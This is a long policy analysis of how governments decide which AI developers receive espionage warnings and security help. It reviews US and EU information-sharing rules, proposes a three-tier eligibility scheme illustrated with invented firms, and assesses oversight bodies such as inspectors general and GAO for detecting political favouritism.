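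The Pentagon fears that Anthropic might cut off its service over "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That fear is a good reason for the military not to depend on Claude. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* states the basic position that the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell and on what terms. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) also treats the dispute, up to that point, as normal procurement. Alan Rozenshtein told the New York Times that the Pentagon should "just cancel the contract and walk away", according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In the same article, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the attempt to punish the company "beyond the pale". The R Street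 Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* objects that officials had typically reserved the label they gave Anthropic for companies from adversarial nations, so they did not treat Anthropic as they had treated other domestic firms.

These writers drew the distinction for contracts and the supply-chain label, but it also applies to threat warnings. The NSA's services for contractors protect Pentagon information, so a company that no longer holds any can fairly lose them. An FBI warning about a spy protects the public from the theft of a powerful model, which would be just as harmful after the army had stopped using the model. The government also still wanted Anthropic's Mythos model for its own cyber defence, so it had an interest in keeping the model out of foreign hands.

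People who think a private company should never be able to refuse the military in wartime will reject this distinction. The Defense Production Act gives them a more direct remedy, because it is a law about compelling supply.

#### Public criticism of officials

Criticising a minister or a president is not a fair reason to deny a developer security help, because it doesn't make the developer easier to steal from or a briefing less useful. Even some firm believers in presidential power reject punishing businesses for criticism. The Washington Legal Foundation defends the theory that the president controls the whole executive branch. Writing for the foundation in *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, Morgan (2026) argues that this control is only a power to carry out the laws faithfully, and does not let a president punish businesses for what they say.

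Officials could fairly stop sending classified details to a developer that publishes a classified warning to embarrass the government, because they would be responding to the leak. They would still need evidence of the leak, and they should do the same to a friendly company that leaked.

An official who withholds security help to punish a developer for criticism will rarely admit it. The official is more likely to cite weak security or a suspected spy, and the claim may even be true. The useful check is whether a friendlier developer with the same problem still gets briefings.

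## What eligibility rules would leave less room for favouritism?

Officials who can choose whom to warn can favour a friendly developer without breaking any rule. An eligibility rule would narrow that choice by fixing in advance who gets help, what they get and how soon. Governments already have such rules for people in physical danger, companies under cyberattack and defence contractors. None of these rules requires an agency to warn an AI developer about a spy, but they contain most of what such a rule would need.

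### Four existing schemes

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What the government owes | How fast | Exceptions | If officials fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to warn (2015) | Anyone facing a credible and specific threat of killing, serious injury or kidnapping | A warning | "Timely", with no fixed limit | Waivers, for example to protect a source | The victim has no enforceable right |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Any company; staff need clearances for classified data | Procedures for sharing threat data, but no particular warning | "Timely", with no fixed limit | Classified information, sources and methods | Inspectors general report to Congress every two years |
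| Pentagon programme for defence contractors | Contractors whose systems handle covered defence information | A place in the programme | No deadline in the eligibility rules | Further conditions for classified data | No penalty in the eligibility rules |
| EU NIS2 directive (2022) | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, and some smaller ones | A reply to a reported incident, and advice on request | Within 24 hours "where possible" | The words "where possible" | Fines for firms that fail to report, but none for a team that fails to reply |

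#### Threats to life

The American duty to warn is the closest model for espionage warnings, because it depends on what an agency knows and doesn't require the victim to ask. The obligation goes back several decades in principle, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015). James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, formalized it in July 2015 by signing Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, issued by his office (ODNI). An agency with credible and specific information about an impending attack must warn the intended victim or whoever protects them. The duty also covers foreigners and threats against a place of business.

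One senior officer confirms that a threat is credible and specific, and another decides whether to waive the duty to warn. If no ground for a waiver applies, agencies must resolve doubts in favour of warning. They must also record their reasons for not warning someone. An official who wanted a critic to go unwarned would therefore need a colleague's cooperation and a written justification.

An agency may choose not to warn a victim if the victim already knows of the threat, if there is no reasonable way to warn them, or if a warning would unduly endanger a source or an intelligence operation, including a foreign partner's. It may also choose not to warn people such as terrorists and drug traffickers. These grounds are only examples, so each agency can add others in its own procedures.

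The duty would be harder to apply to spying. Murder plots are rare and usually reach a crisis, while a foreign service may study hundreds of companies for years. Agencies could not warn every company that appeared in an intercept. A rule for developers would have to drop the requirement that the threat be "impending" and define "specific", perhaps to mean that the information identifies a targeted developer, one of its employees or a technical trace it could search for.

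Congress has since put part of the process into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*, an agency that warns someone in the United States must also notify the FBI's director, who keeps a record of these warnings. Only the directive requires agencies to record the warnings they withhold, and the director of national intelligence could replace the directive without asking Congress.

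#### Sharing under the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act required four senior officials, including the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to write procedures for sharing threat data with companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* (2015), the procedures must cover classified data for people with clearances, data that agencies can declassify, and information about threats to a particular company. The government must also be able to share threat data in real time.

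But the Act creates no duty to warn, and sharing information with one company doesn't give that company or any other a right to similar information, according to sections 1503 and 1505 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. Inspectors general check whether agencies passed on threat data in a timely and adequate way, but section 1506 ties that review to data that others had shared with the government, so it may not cover a warning that began with an agency's own intelligence.

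Nothing in the Act permits an agency to make sharing threat indicators with a company, or awarding it a contract, conditional on the company sharing its own indicators (the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* (2015)). This provision limits what agencies can claim the Act authorises, but does not expressly forbid them to impose the condition under some other power. It also covers only that condition, so it would not apply to an agency that withheld indicators until a developer stopped criticising the president.

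The provision matters for proposals to reward a safety coalition. If a coalition required its members to share threat data, and agencies gave indicators only to members, the agencies would indirectly impose a condition that Congress chose not to authorise.

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, until 30 September 2025. It has since let the Act lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and the latest short extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked congressional leaders to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill by early November.

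Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) traces the delay in renewing the Act to Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul will support a long renewal only with an amendment that would stop the government from restricting speech by "sending the FBI to Facebook and threatening them". His worry about officials pressing companies over speech is reasonable, but his condition has kept the Act on short extensions. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call he had seen little change in sharing so far, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He also wanted Congress to update the Act's definitions to cover distillation attacks.

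Even a renewed Act would do little about spies on a developer's staff, because it deals with threats to computer systems.

#### The Pentagon's programme for contractors

Any defence contractor that meets the published requirements may join the Pentagon's voluntary cybersecurity programme, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *DoD's DIB CS Program*. Until 2024 a company also needed a Secret-level facility clearance, which required a sponsor. The Department of Defense (2024) then opened the programme to every contractor that runs an unclassified system handling covered defence information, which is sensitive but unclassified military information. Industrial Cyber's *New DoD final rule focuses on cybersecurity efforts* reports that the department now asks about clearances only when a company wants classified data.

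Under *32 C.F.R. § 236.7* (2015), a contractor that wants classified data needs an active Secret clearance, approved storage, an account for handling communications security material and access to the Pentagon's secure networks. A company can check for itself whether it meets most of these requirements.

The 2024 change is a useful precedent for AI developers because the department stopped requiring a clearance for help that did not involve secrets. But eligible contractors can join the programme without having a right to any particular warning, and, as with the NSA's services, their eligibility ends when their defence work does.

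#### Replies to reported incidents in Europe

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) requires member states to make organisations in important sectors report serious cyber incidents. A firm sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report after a month, according to Legiscope's *NIS2 incident reporting*. The national response team, or the authority that supervises the firm, must then give the firm initial feedback "without undue delay", and within 24 hours where possible. It must also provide advice and technical support if the firm asks, according to Advisera's *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 23*.

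The 24 hours start when the team receives the firm's early warning. Both sides can date that moment, so a European firm could prove that it had waited a week for a reply. An ignored firm would still need a remedy in national law, or could complain to the European Commission, which can take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law.

The duty begins only after a firm has noticed a break-in, and an AI developer may not qualify for a reply at all. The directive covers organisations in 18 sectors that have at least 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, according to the compliance guide *NIS2 Directive*. AI development is not one of them, though a developer that sells cloud services might be covered.

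### Who could certify a developer?

If agencies reserve some help for firms that meet a security standard, someone has to decide which firms meet it. The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues outlines three certification schemes for AI developers, and they differ in how easily politics could affect the result.

Under mandatory standards, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department to inspect every developer of high-risk models. Mitch and colleagues expect this to achieve the best security at the highest cost to industry. Inspections would cover the government's critics and friends alike, but the institute would answer to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss.

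An authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services. Independent assessors would examine developers, and the General Services Administration (GSA) would run the programme. Only developers that wanted federal customers would apply. The GSA's suspension of Anthropic's models suggests that a developer could lose its authorisation, and the security help that depends on it, in a political dispute.

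An industry consortium could certify its own members, using outside auditors, a review committee and a public registry. But the committee members might work for an applicant's competitors.

Mitch and colleagues rated these schemes for security, compliance and burden, but not for favouritism. A mixture of them would probably leave the least room for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could publish the standard, accredited private auditors could test developers against it, and a developer that passed would qualify without a further decision by an official. If developers chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, so assigning accredited auditors at random would be better.

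Letting firms certify themselves would remove officials from the decision, but self-certification has a poor record. The Pentagon at first accepted contractors' own statements that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Health regulators also found widespread failures when they began auditing organisations that had assessed their own protection of patient records.

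The standard also has to be specific, since "record every copy of the weights" leaves an auditor much less to interpret than "protect the weights adequately". Mitch and colleagues say flexible standards suit different kinds of company and adapt to new threats, but they acknowledge that such standards give regulators more discretion and are harder to supervise. A fixed checklist would go out of date faster, but for security help that may be acceptable if the institute revises the list every year.

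Many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees find the security rules for defence work a serious barrier, and some give up on such work. The government has responded with free advice and training. A certification scheme for AI developers could offer the same help, since a start-up with one valuable model may have no security team.

### A scheme in three tiers

Officials need more discretion over who receives a classified briefing than over whether to warn a developer that someone is stealing its files. A single test for all security help would therefore be too strict for urgent warnings or too loose for classified briefings. The scheme below uses three tiers, and its deadlines are illustrative.

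| Tier | Who qualifies | What agencies owe | Deadline | Permitted reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warnings | Every developer that a foreign state is targeting | A specific warning, and a first reply after a reported break-in | 72 hours after an officer finds the threat credible and specific; 24 hours if a theft is under way or the developer reports a break-in | Danger to a source; risk of alerting a suspect; developer already knows |
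| Standard help | Any developer that passes an audit against a published standard | Technical threat data, staff checks, security assessments | Decision in 30 days, then a place in a queue | Failed audit, with a list of faults to fix |
| Classified partnership | Developers that apply and pass an individual assessment | Classified briefings and joint work | Decision in 120 days, with written reasons | Published grounds, such as foreign control or lack of secure storage |

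Urgent warnings have no entry requirement because a theft hurts the public however good or bad the developer's security is. This tier follows the duty to warn in favouring a warning when in doubt, using two officers and recording the reasons for silence. It adds a closed list of exceptions, and a decision to stay silent lapses after 30 days unless an officer renews it. When several developers are targets, the agency would have to send them all the warning at the same time.

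The rule on replying to reported break-ins comes from the European directive. An overstretched response team might take days to reach the building, but it could tell the developer within 24 hours which systems to disconnect.

For standard help, the certificate would replace an official's opinion of the developer. The Pentagon's programme works similarly, though eligibility depends on whether a company handles defence information, which has little to do with how attractive its models are to a spy. The standard should require only measures a developer can take alone.

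Officials would still use their judgement in choosing developers for classified partnership, but a developer could apply directly, without waiting for an agency to sponsor it. If officials missed the deadline for a decision, the application would go to someone more senior, because approving it automatically might put secrets in the wrong hands. Part of the reasons for a decision could be classified, but officials would have to give the developer as much as they could in unclassified form.

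### Four invented developers

Suppose the FBI learns that a foreign intelligence service's recruiters have used false names to approach engineers at four AI developers. Aster's chief executive often praises the president. Bracken opposes the administration's AI policy and has passed every security audit. Corrin has just failed an audit because 40 of its engineers can copy model weights without leaving a record. Delmar has good security, but a foreign government's investment fund owns 22 per cent of it and has a seat on the board.

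An officer finds the threat credible and specific on 2 March, so the FBI must warn all four developers by 5 March. They all get the same list of false names at the same time, regardless of whom their security chiefs know at the bureau.

Aster and Bracken both hold certificates, so both get technical threat data, staff checks and a place in the queue for a security assessment. Bracken also applies for classified partnership. The agency rejects the application on day 118 and says Bracken's secure room does not meet the published specification. Bracken rebuilds the room and applies again. If the agency then finds a different fault that it could have mentioned the first time, Bracken has written evidence that it may be being treated unfairly.

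Corrin keeps its right to urgent warnings but loses its place in the queue for an assessment. It learns from the auditor's report which fault to correct, limits copying to six engineers and starts logging every copy. A second auditor confirms the changes in April, and Corrin rejoins the queue.

Delmar passes the audit and gets standard help, but its investor complicates the delivery. If the recruiters work for the same government as the fund, the FBI could brief Delmar's security chief and ask her not to tell the fund's director. Classified partnership is harder. The government already lets cleared companies keep foreign shareholders under certain arrangements, such as a board resolution that bars the shareholder from classified matters. Officials would have to decide whether that is enough for a 22 per cent stake with a board seat, and they could reasonably disagree. They could also accept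 a resolution from a friendly developer with a similar investor but tell Delmar to buy the fund out.

#### What officials could still do to Bracken

The FBI has no duty to warn about a threat it hasn't looked for. If a supervisor assigned three agents to watch for recruiters around Aster and none to Bracken, Bracken would get fewer warnings even though the FBI had obeyed every rule. Eligibility rules can't easily fix this, because investigators have to be free to follow leads.

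An officer could also decide that the information about Bracken was not quite specific enough, or that warning Bracken would endanger a source. A second officer's review makes this harder, particularly if she sees the file without the developer's name, though with perhaps a dozen frontier developers she could often guess it. Or the officer could send the warning on time but leave out the useful part. The rule could require the agency to send the same text to every developer facing the same threat, but if only Bracken is targeted, there is no other text to compare its warning with.

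The queue for assessments gives officials another chance. Suppose that one team is free and the agency ranks developers by the loss that a visit would prevent:

priority = damage from a theft × reduction in the yearly chance of theft

In an invented example, a theft would cost the country $30 billion if the model were Aster's and $50 billion if it were Bracken's. A visit would cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points at either firm. Aster therefore scores $600 million a year and Bracken $1 billion, so the team goes to Bracken first. If an official estimates one point for Bracken instead of two, its score falls to $500 million and Aster goes first, and nobody could prove that two was the right number.

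A lottery between the two developers would remove the official's choice. It would prevent an expected loss of $800 million, compared with $1 billion under an honest ranking and $600 million under the dishonest one, so it is better than the ranking only if officials would cheat more than half the time. A more practical rule might sort developers into a few broad bands by how dangerous their models are and use a lottery within each band.

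### Delivery through an industry sharing centre

Officials would have fewer chances to choose who gets warnings if they sent them to the whole industry at once. Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, which collect threat data from agencies and members and share it with everyone. A bipartisan Senate group suggested that one for AI might be appropriate, as CSET noted, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also proposed one. The 2015 Act already requires its procedures to use such centres as far as practicable.

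In the invented example, the FBI would send the recruiters' false names to the centre, which would pass them to Aster, Bracken, Corrin and Delmar at the same time. The Act would protect the four from antitrust claims when they compared what they had seen, as long as they exchanged only threat data and related help and did not use the centre to fix prices or boycott a rival.

Warnings about one person should not go through a centre. If Bracken has hired a spy, the FBI must still tell Bracken directly, and its competitors should not find out. Officials could also bypass the centre by sending it vague bulletins and phoning favoured developers with the details. A rule could address this by requiring any agency that gives technical threat data to one developer to send the same data to the centre within a day, unless the data concern only that developer.

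If the centre's founders set its fees and admission rules, they could also keep out a rival, as the members of a safety coalition could. Admission should therefore depend on the same published test as urgent warnings, and a developer that declined to join should still receive the unclassified warnings. The centre would then speed up help that every developer was already entitled to.

### Criteria that fit one firm

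Officials who can no longer choose which developers get help may still be able to choose the eligibility criteria. Each criterion below has a legitimate purpose, but an official could also pick it to exclude particular developers.

| Criterion | Respectable purpose | Whom it might be meant to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a federal contract | Protects government information | A developer the government has stopped buying from |
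| No lawsuit against a federal agency in the past two years | Avoids sharing secrets with an opponent in court | A developer that challenged a penalty |
| No foreign investor above 20 per cent | Limits foreign control | Delmar, with 22 per cent |
| Accepts all lawful military uses | Keeps defence supplies reliable | A developer with limits like Anthropic's |
| Has trained a model above a set amount of computing | Concentrates help on the most dangerous models | A small critic just below the line |

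The criterion on lawsuits is plainly unfair because it has nothing to do with security. The limit on foreign investors is harder to judge, because foreign control is a real risk and any fixed percentage will fall just above or below someone's stake. It would matter whether officials could explain why they chose 20 percent rather than 25, and whether they chose it before or after looking at Delmar.

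Before adopting a criterion, an agency could test it on every known developer and publish how many would fail and why. Agencies already do something similar for cost. The Department of Homeland Security estimated what its security rules for chemical plants would cost the plants, and nuclear regulators do the same for new rules. Estimating exclusions too would take little extra work because there are so few frontier developers. If a criterion excluded only one developer, and that developer had criticised the government, officials would have to defend the criterion in public.

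Criteria can also avoid sharp cut-offs. A rule could require more separation as a foreign investor's stake grows, instead of excluding every developer with a foreign investor above 20 per cent. It could require a board resolution at 10 per cent and independent directors at 30 per cent, and bar the developer from classified work only when the investor has control. An official would then gain little by changing one threshold. Publishing criteria several months before enforcing them would give developers time to comply, but a developer can't comply with a criterion about its past, such as an old lawsuit.

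Who can change the criteria also matters. A president can rewrite a directive in a day. Changing a regulation usually requires notice and public comment, although the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and officials might claim that exemption here. Only Congress can change a statute, so a statute is the hardest of the three to tailor to one firm. But the 2015 Act, despite broad support in both parties, depends on extensions of a few months because one committee chairman objects to renewing it.

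## Who could check that the rules are followed?

An official who breaks an eligibility rule will probably do it in a classified file that the developer never sees. To catch this, a reviewer must be able to open the file and report what is in it without risking dismissal. No body in the United States or Britain fully meets both conditions.

### The existing overseers

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Who can remove its members |
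|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Nearly all of their department's records, but the department's head can block work on intelligence matters | Nothing; they report, and refer crimes to prosecutors | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |
| US congressional intelligence committees | By law, all significant intelligence activities; in practice, what agencies hand over | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | The leaders of each chamber |
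| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most of government, but little about counterintelligence | Nothing; it recommends | Congress, for its head |
| US hearings for contractors' employees | One person's clearance file | A decision on that person's clearance, subject to appeal | The Pentagon |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret material, unless a minister vetoes it | Nothing; it reports to Parliament | The Commons or Lords, for their own members |
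| UK Security Vetting Appeals Panel | One person's vetting file | Nothing; it advises the department's head | The government |

Inspectors general are auditors and investigators who work inside a department but also report to Congress. There are more than 70, and the president appoints 36 of them, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (2025). The Justice Department's inspector general covers the FBI, Homeland Security's covers CISA, the Pentagon's covers DCSA, and the NSA has its own.

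The Secretary of Homeland Security may stop an inspector general's inquiry into intelligence or counterintelligence to protect national security. The attorney general and the defence secretary have similar powers, which would cover almost any review of threat warnings. But the Homeland Security secretary must give written reasons for stopping an inquiry, and the inspector general must then tell the president and Congress whether he agrees.

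GAO, which audits the government for Congress, is better protected but has less access to information. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. But intelligence agencies generally don't open their counterintelligence operations to GAO's auditors, and GAO cannot sue for records that the president has classed as counterintelligence. It could check how long clearances take at different companies or where CISA sends its response teams, but not why the FBI didn't warn a company about a spy.

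By law, agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can therefore ask about a missing warning, as long as they know there was something to warn about.

Of these American checks, only the hearing for a contractor's employee who is refused a clearance ends in a binding decision. The judge considers only that person's trustworthiness, so the hearing is a poor place to ask why officials reopened the files of everyone at one company. In Britain, employees who have exhausted their department's own appeals can go to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, but the department's head makes the final decision.

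Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition. The committee can normally examine only operations that have ended, so it could not easily ask about a spy MI5 was still watching. The prime minister also sees its reports before publication. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference, and he did not clear it until after the December election. His office said the checks before publication were routine.

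### The American overseers since January 2025

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general with identical emails that cited "changing priorities". In *Undoing Accountability*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Pasternak (2026) counts 21 dismissals by the following March. Trump said the dismissals were "a very common thing to do" and that those dismissed were "not my people". He has one good precedent in Ronald Reagan, who dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, though he later rehired some. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one. It is harder to defend the timing of a later dismissal, when Trump fired the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID a day after that official published a warning about the effects of the administration's cuts.

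The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general and, since 2022, a substantive reason for each removal. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump's January dismissals of inspectors general were unlawful. She did not reinstate anyone because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again, according to *2025 dismissals of U.S. inspectors general*. The notice rule may slow a president down and embarrass him, but it does not protect an inspector general he is determined to remove. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) argues for stronger legal protection.

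Some of the replacements had worked for the people they now oversee. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that Trump appointed Cheryl Mason, a former senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs, as that department's inspector general. Many inspector general posts are empty, although counts differ. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* gives its figure in the title, while Miller testified to the Senate's small business committee that it was above 75 per cent. However, GAO found in 2018 that offices with acting inspectors general could still do their jobs, according to Good Morning America.

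These offices are now doing less, however. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the inspectors general of Cabinet departments issued 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024. Their staff had shrunk by 19 per cent since December 2024, and the three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. Government shutdowns probably explain some of the decline, and the Partnership did not judge the quality of the reports. The administration wants further budget cuts in 2027, but Congress rejected many of those it sought for 2026, according to Government Executive (2026).

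#### The blocked counterintelligence audit

The dispute at the Department of Homeland Security involves the kind of review closest to what an eligibility rule would need. Senator Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the department, released a letter that its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to Congress on 2 March 2026. Cuffari listed 11 cases in which officials had denied his office records or access. In one, the department's intelligence office blocked his auditors from a counterintelligence database they needed to audit how it conducts counterintelligence investigations. The department had also ended his investigators' standing access to its records on people with clearances.

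The department's general counsel, James Percival, wanted more justification for each request and objected to "fishing expeditions". He had some reason for caution, because a leak becomes more likely as more people can search a counterintelligence database. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, denied blocking Cuffari's work. But Cuffari said no secretary had ever sent him the written notice that the law requires for stopping an inquiry on national security grounds. If he is right, officials obstructed the audit without triggering the report to Congress that is supposed to follow.

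Percival had also told Cuffari that Noem claimed the power to end his investigations, according to NBC News' *DHS warned its independent watchdog that Noem can kill its investigations* (2026). Noem later asked for a list of all his open cases to consider which to end. She left office in March, and in July Cuffari opened a review of how the department had reassigned senior staff under her, according to Federal News Network's *DHS IG investigating reassignments of senior staff under Noem* (2026).

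#### Congress and GAO

In November 2026 American intelligence officials briefed staff of both intelligence committees for two hours about the businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both committees asked for the classified memo on her that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had drafted that spring, but did not get it, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. The treasury and commerce secretaries and the US trade representative had received it.

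The briefing also weakened the espionage claim. Officials said she had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer since at least spring 2025, but that they had no indication so far that China had assigned her to collect information on Huang or that she had passed on anything of significant value. China denies that she is a spy. Without the memo, the committees cannot easily judge whether officials were right not to warn Huang.

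Party leaders control who sits on the committees. In January 2025 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, replaced Mike Turner as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner said Johnson had mentioned "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's Florida home. Johnson called it a House decision. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Aides Start Secret Betting Pool on Top Goon’s Downfall*, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so they can then issue subpoenas that Republican chairmen would not issue.

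GAO had an acting head in May 2026, according to GAO's Office of Inspector General (2026). The last Comptroller General's term ended in December 2025, and Trump can nominate the next one.

### Why six firms are too few for statistics

Suppose a reviewer ranks six developers by how well agencies warn them, and two of the six are known critics of the government. There are 15 ways to choose two firms out of six:

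(6 × 5) ÷ 2 = 15

If criticism had no effect on treatment, two critics among six firms would still be the two worst-treated 1 time in 15, or about 6.7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Officials could therefore treat both critics worst, and a statistician who followed the convention would report no significant evidence of bias. With three critics, the probability would be exactly 5 per cent, because there are 20 ways to choose three firms from six, so the result would still narrowly miss the threshold.

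Each firm may receive dozens of warnings, so counting warnings instead of firms gives a larger sample, but it can't show why some firms receive fewer. Suppose four friendly developers got 40 warnings each and the two critics got 20 each. If every warning had been equally likely to go to any of the six firms, the chance of the critics receiving so few would be less than 1 in 10,000. This shows only that the firms differ. The critics might be smaller, have less valuable models, or employ nobody who used to work at the FBI. Each of these differences would affect all of a firm's warnings, so another hundred warnings would measure the gap between the firms more precisely without explaining it.

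The test would be more useful with a dozen developers, but still fragile. With two critics among the 12, the probability that both would be treated worst by chance is 1 in 66, or 1.5 per cent. If one critic were treated worst and the other only fourth worst, the probability would rise to about 6 per cent, because four of the 66 possible pairs of rankings would be at least as bad.

An inspector general does not need a statistically significant result to open a file. A reviewer could use a ranking to choose which files to read first, but the evidence of bias would have to come from the decisions themselves.

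### What agencies would have to write down

Delay is the easiest kind of favouritism to hide, so the record of each decision needs to include the date the agency received the information and the date it told each firm. An official could get around the 72-hour deadline for urgent warnings by putting off the finding that a threat is credible and specific, and only the date the information arrived would reveal the delay.

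A warning can arrive on time and still be useless, so the agency also has to keep the text it sent to each firm and note what it left out. On the day of each decision, including a decision to stay silent, it should record the names of the people who decided and their reasons, because an explanation written after a complaint is much weaker evidence. The system should keep every earlier version of these records so that nobody can improve a reason later unnoticed.

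The record should also include any contact with political staff about the case. Such contact is common, and often legitimate, since members of Congress are supposed to speak up for the people they represent. Some prominent decisions by Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, including a pause in traffic stops by immigration agents, followed personal approaches from members of Congress, according to Axios' *When Mullin's friends in Congress call, DHS answers* (2026). But a reviewer can't tell an ordinary request from a political favour unless someone made a note of the contact.

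Suppose the FBI learns that a foreign intelligence service has set up a fake recruitment firm to approach engineers at two of the invented developers, the friendly Aster and the critical Bracken.

| Entry | Aster | Bracken |
|---|---|---|
| Information reached the FBI | 4 May, 9.10 a.m. | 4 May, 9.10 a.m. |
| FBI told the firm | 5 May, 11 a.m. | 7 May, 8 a.m. |
| Left out | Nothing | The recruiters' email addresses |
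| Who decided, and why | Duty officer; no reason needed | Supervisor; the addresses could expose a source |
| Contact with political staff | None | The director's office rang the supervisor on 5 May |

The FBI warned both firms within 72 hours, so counting missed deadlines would not reveal a problem. But if the addresses could expose a source, giving them to Aster was as dangerous as giving them to the other firm. The supervisor may have a good explanation. For example, the source may have reported on 6 May that the foreign service had become suspicious, and that report would be on file with its own date. If there is no such report, this single case gives the reviewer strong evidence of unequal treatment.

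### How a reviewer could examine the records

The reviewer would need a clearance and permanent access to the records, so that officials could not demand a justification for each request, as Percival did. She could work on the agency's premises and read every decision not to warn a firm, plus a random sample of the warnings. At first she would see the files without the firms' names. When two firms faced the same threat, she would compare what each received and ask the officers involved about any difference.

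Her full report would go to the intelligence committees, and she would publish totals once a year. She might report, for example, that agencies recorded 40 threats to developers, gave 31 warnings on time and 4 late, and stayed silent in 5 cases, and that she disagreed with the decision to stay silent in 2 of those. Figures like these don't identify a firm or a source, but very small totals could. If a foreign service had run the year's only operation against a developer, it would recognise itself in a total of one. She could combine several years to make the numbers larger. The comparison between critics and other firms would have to stay in the classified report, since a group of two critics is easy to identify.

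If a developer complained, the reviewer could reply by saying only whether she had found a failure. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, often tells complainants only whether it has ruled in their favour. Such a limited answer is frustrating for a firm, but it protects the intelligence source.

Congress would have to decide where to put the reviewer. If it created an executive official whom the president could remove only for misconduct, the president would probably argue that the Constitution lets him dismiss anyone who does executive work, and the Supreme Court has been sympathetic to that view. Putting the reviewer in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which belongs to Congress, would avoid this problem. But Congress would have to give GAO the counterintelligence access it now lacks, and the agencies would resist.

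### Ways around the checks

A reviewer who owes her job to the people she oversees may approve everything. Inspectors general have their own overseer, a committee of the council that coordinates their work. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) reports that the committee received 16,245 complaints, reviewed 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports from fiscal year 2021 to the first half of 2025. Many of the complaints may have had little substance, but the committee is unlikely to catch an inspector general who avoids awkward subjects. In 2025 the White House budget office cut off the council's funding, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*. A spokesman for the office accused inspectors general of becoming corrupt and partisan.

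An inspector general's record can also look different under different presidents. In 2022, four years before Cuffari complained to Congress of obstruction, the Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, accused him of blocking two Secret Service investigations that his own staff had recommended, and wanted Biden to remove him (POGO 2022). Sending the reviewer's classified report to members of both parties would make it harder for one compliant overseer to suppress a finding.

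Officials can also keep a decision out of the records. A supervisor could call Aster's security chief from a personal phone, or receive a political request over dinner. In March 2025 senior officials, including Hegseth, discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group chat, with some messages set to delete automatically. An official had added a journalist to the chat by mistake, and the journalist published much of it. The Pentagon's acting inspector general found only afterwards that Hegseth had broken the department's rules by using a personal phone for official business.

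Developers could keep their own logs of contacts with the security agencies, and the reviewer could compare these with the official records. A favoured developer has no reason to volunteer a private tip, so agencies could make the log a condition of non-urgent help. When a theft comes to light, the reviewer could also search the agency's raw intelligence for what it knew beforehand. This search does not require a decision record, but it comes too late to help the developer.

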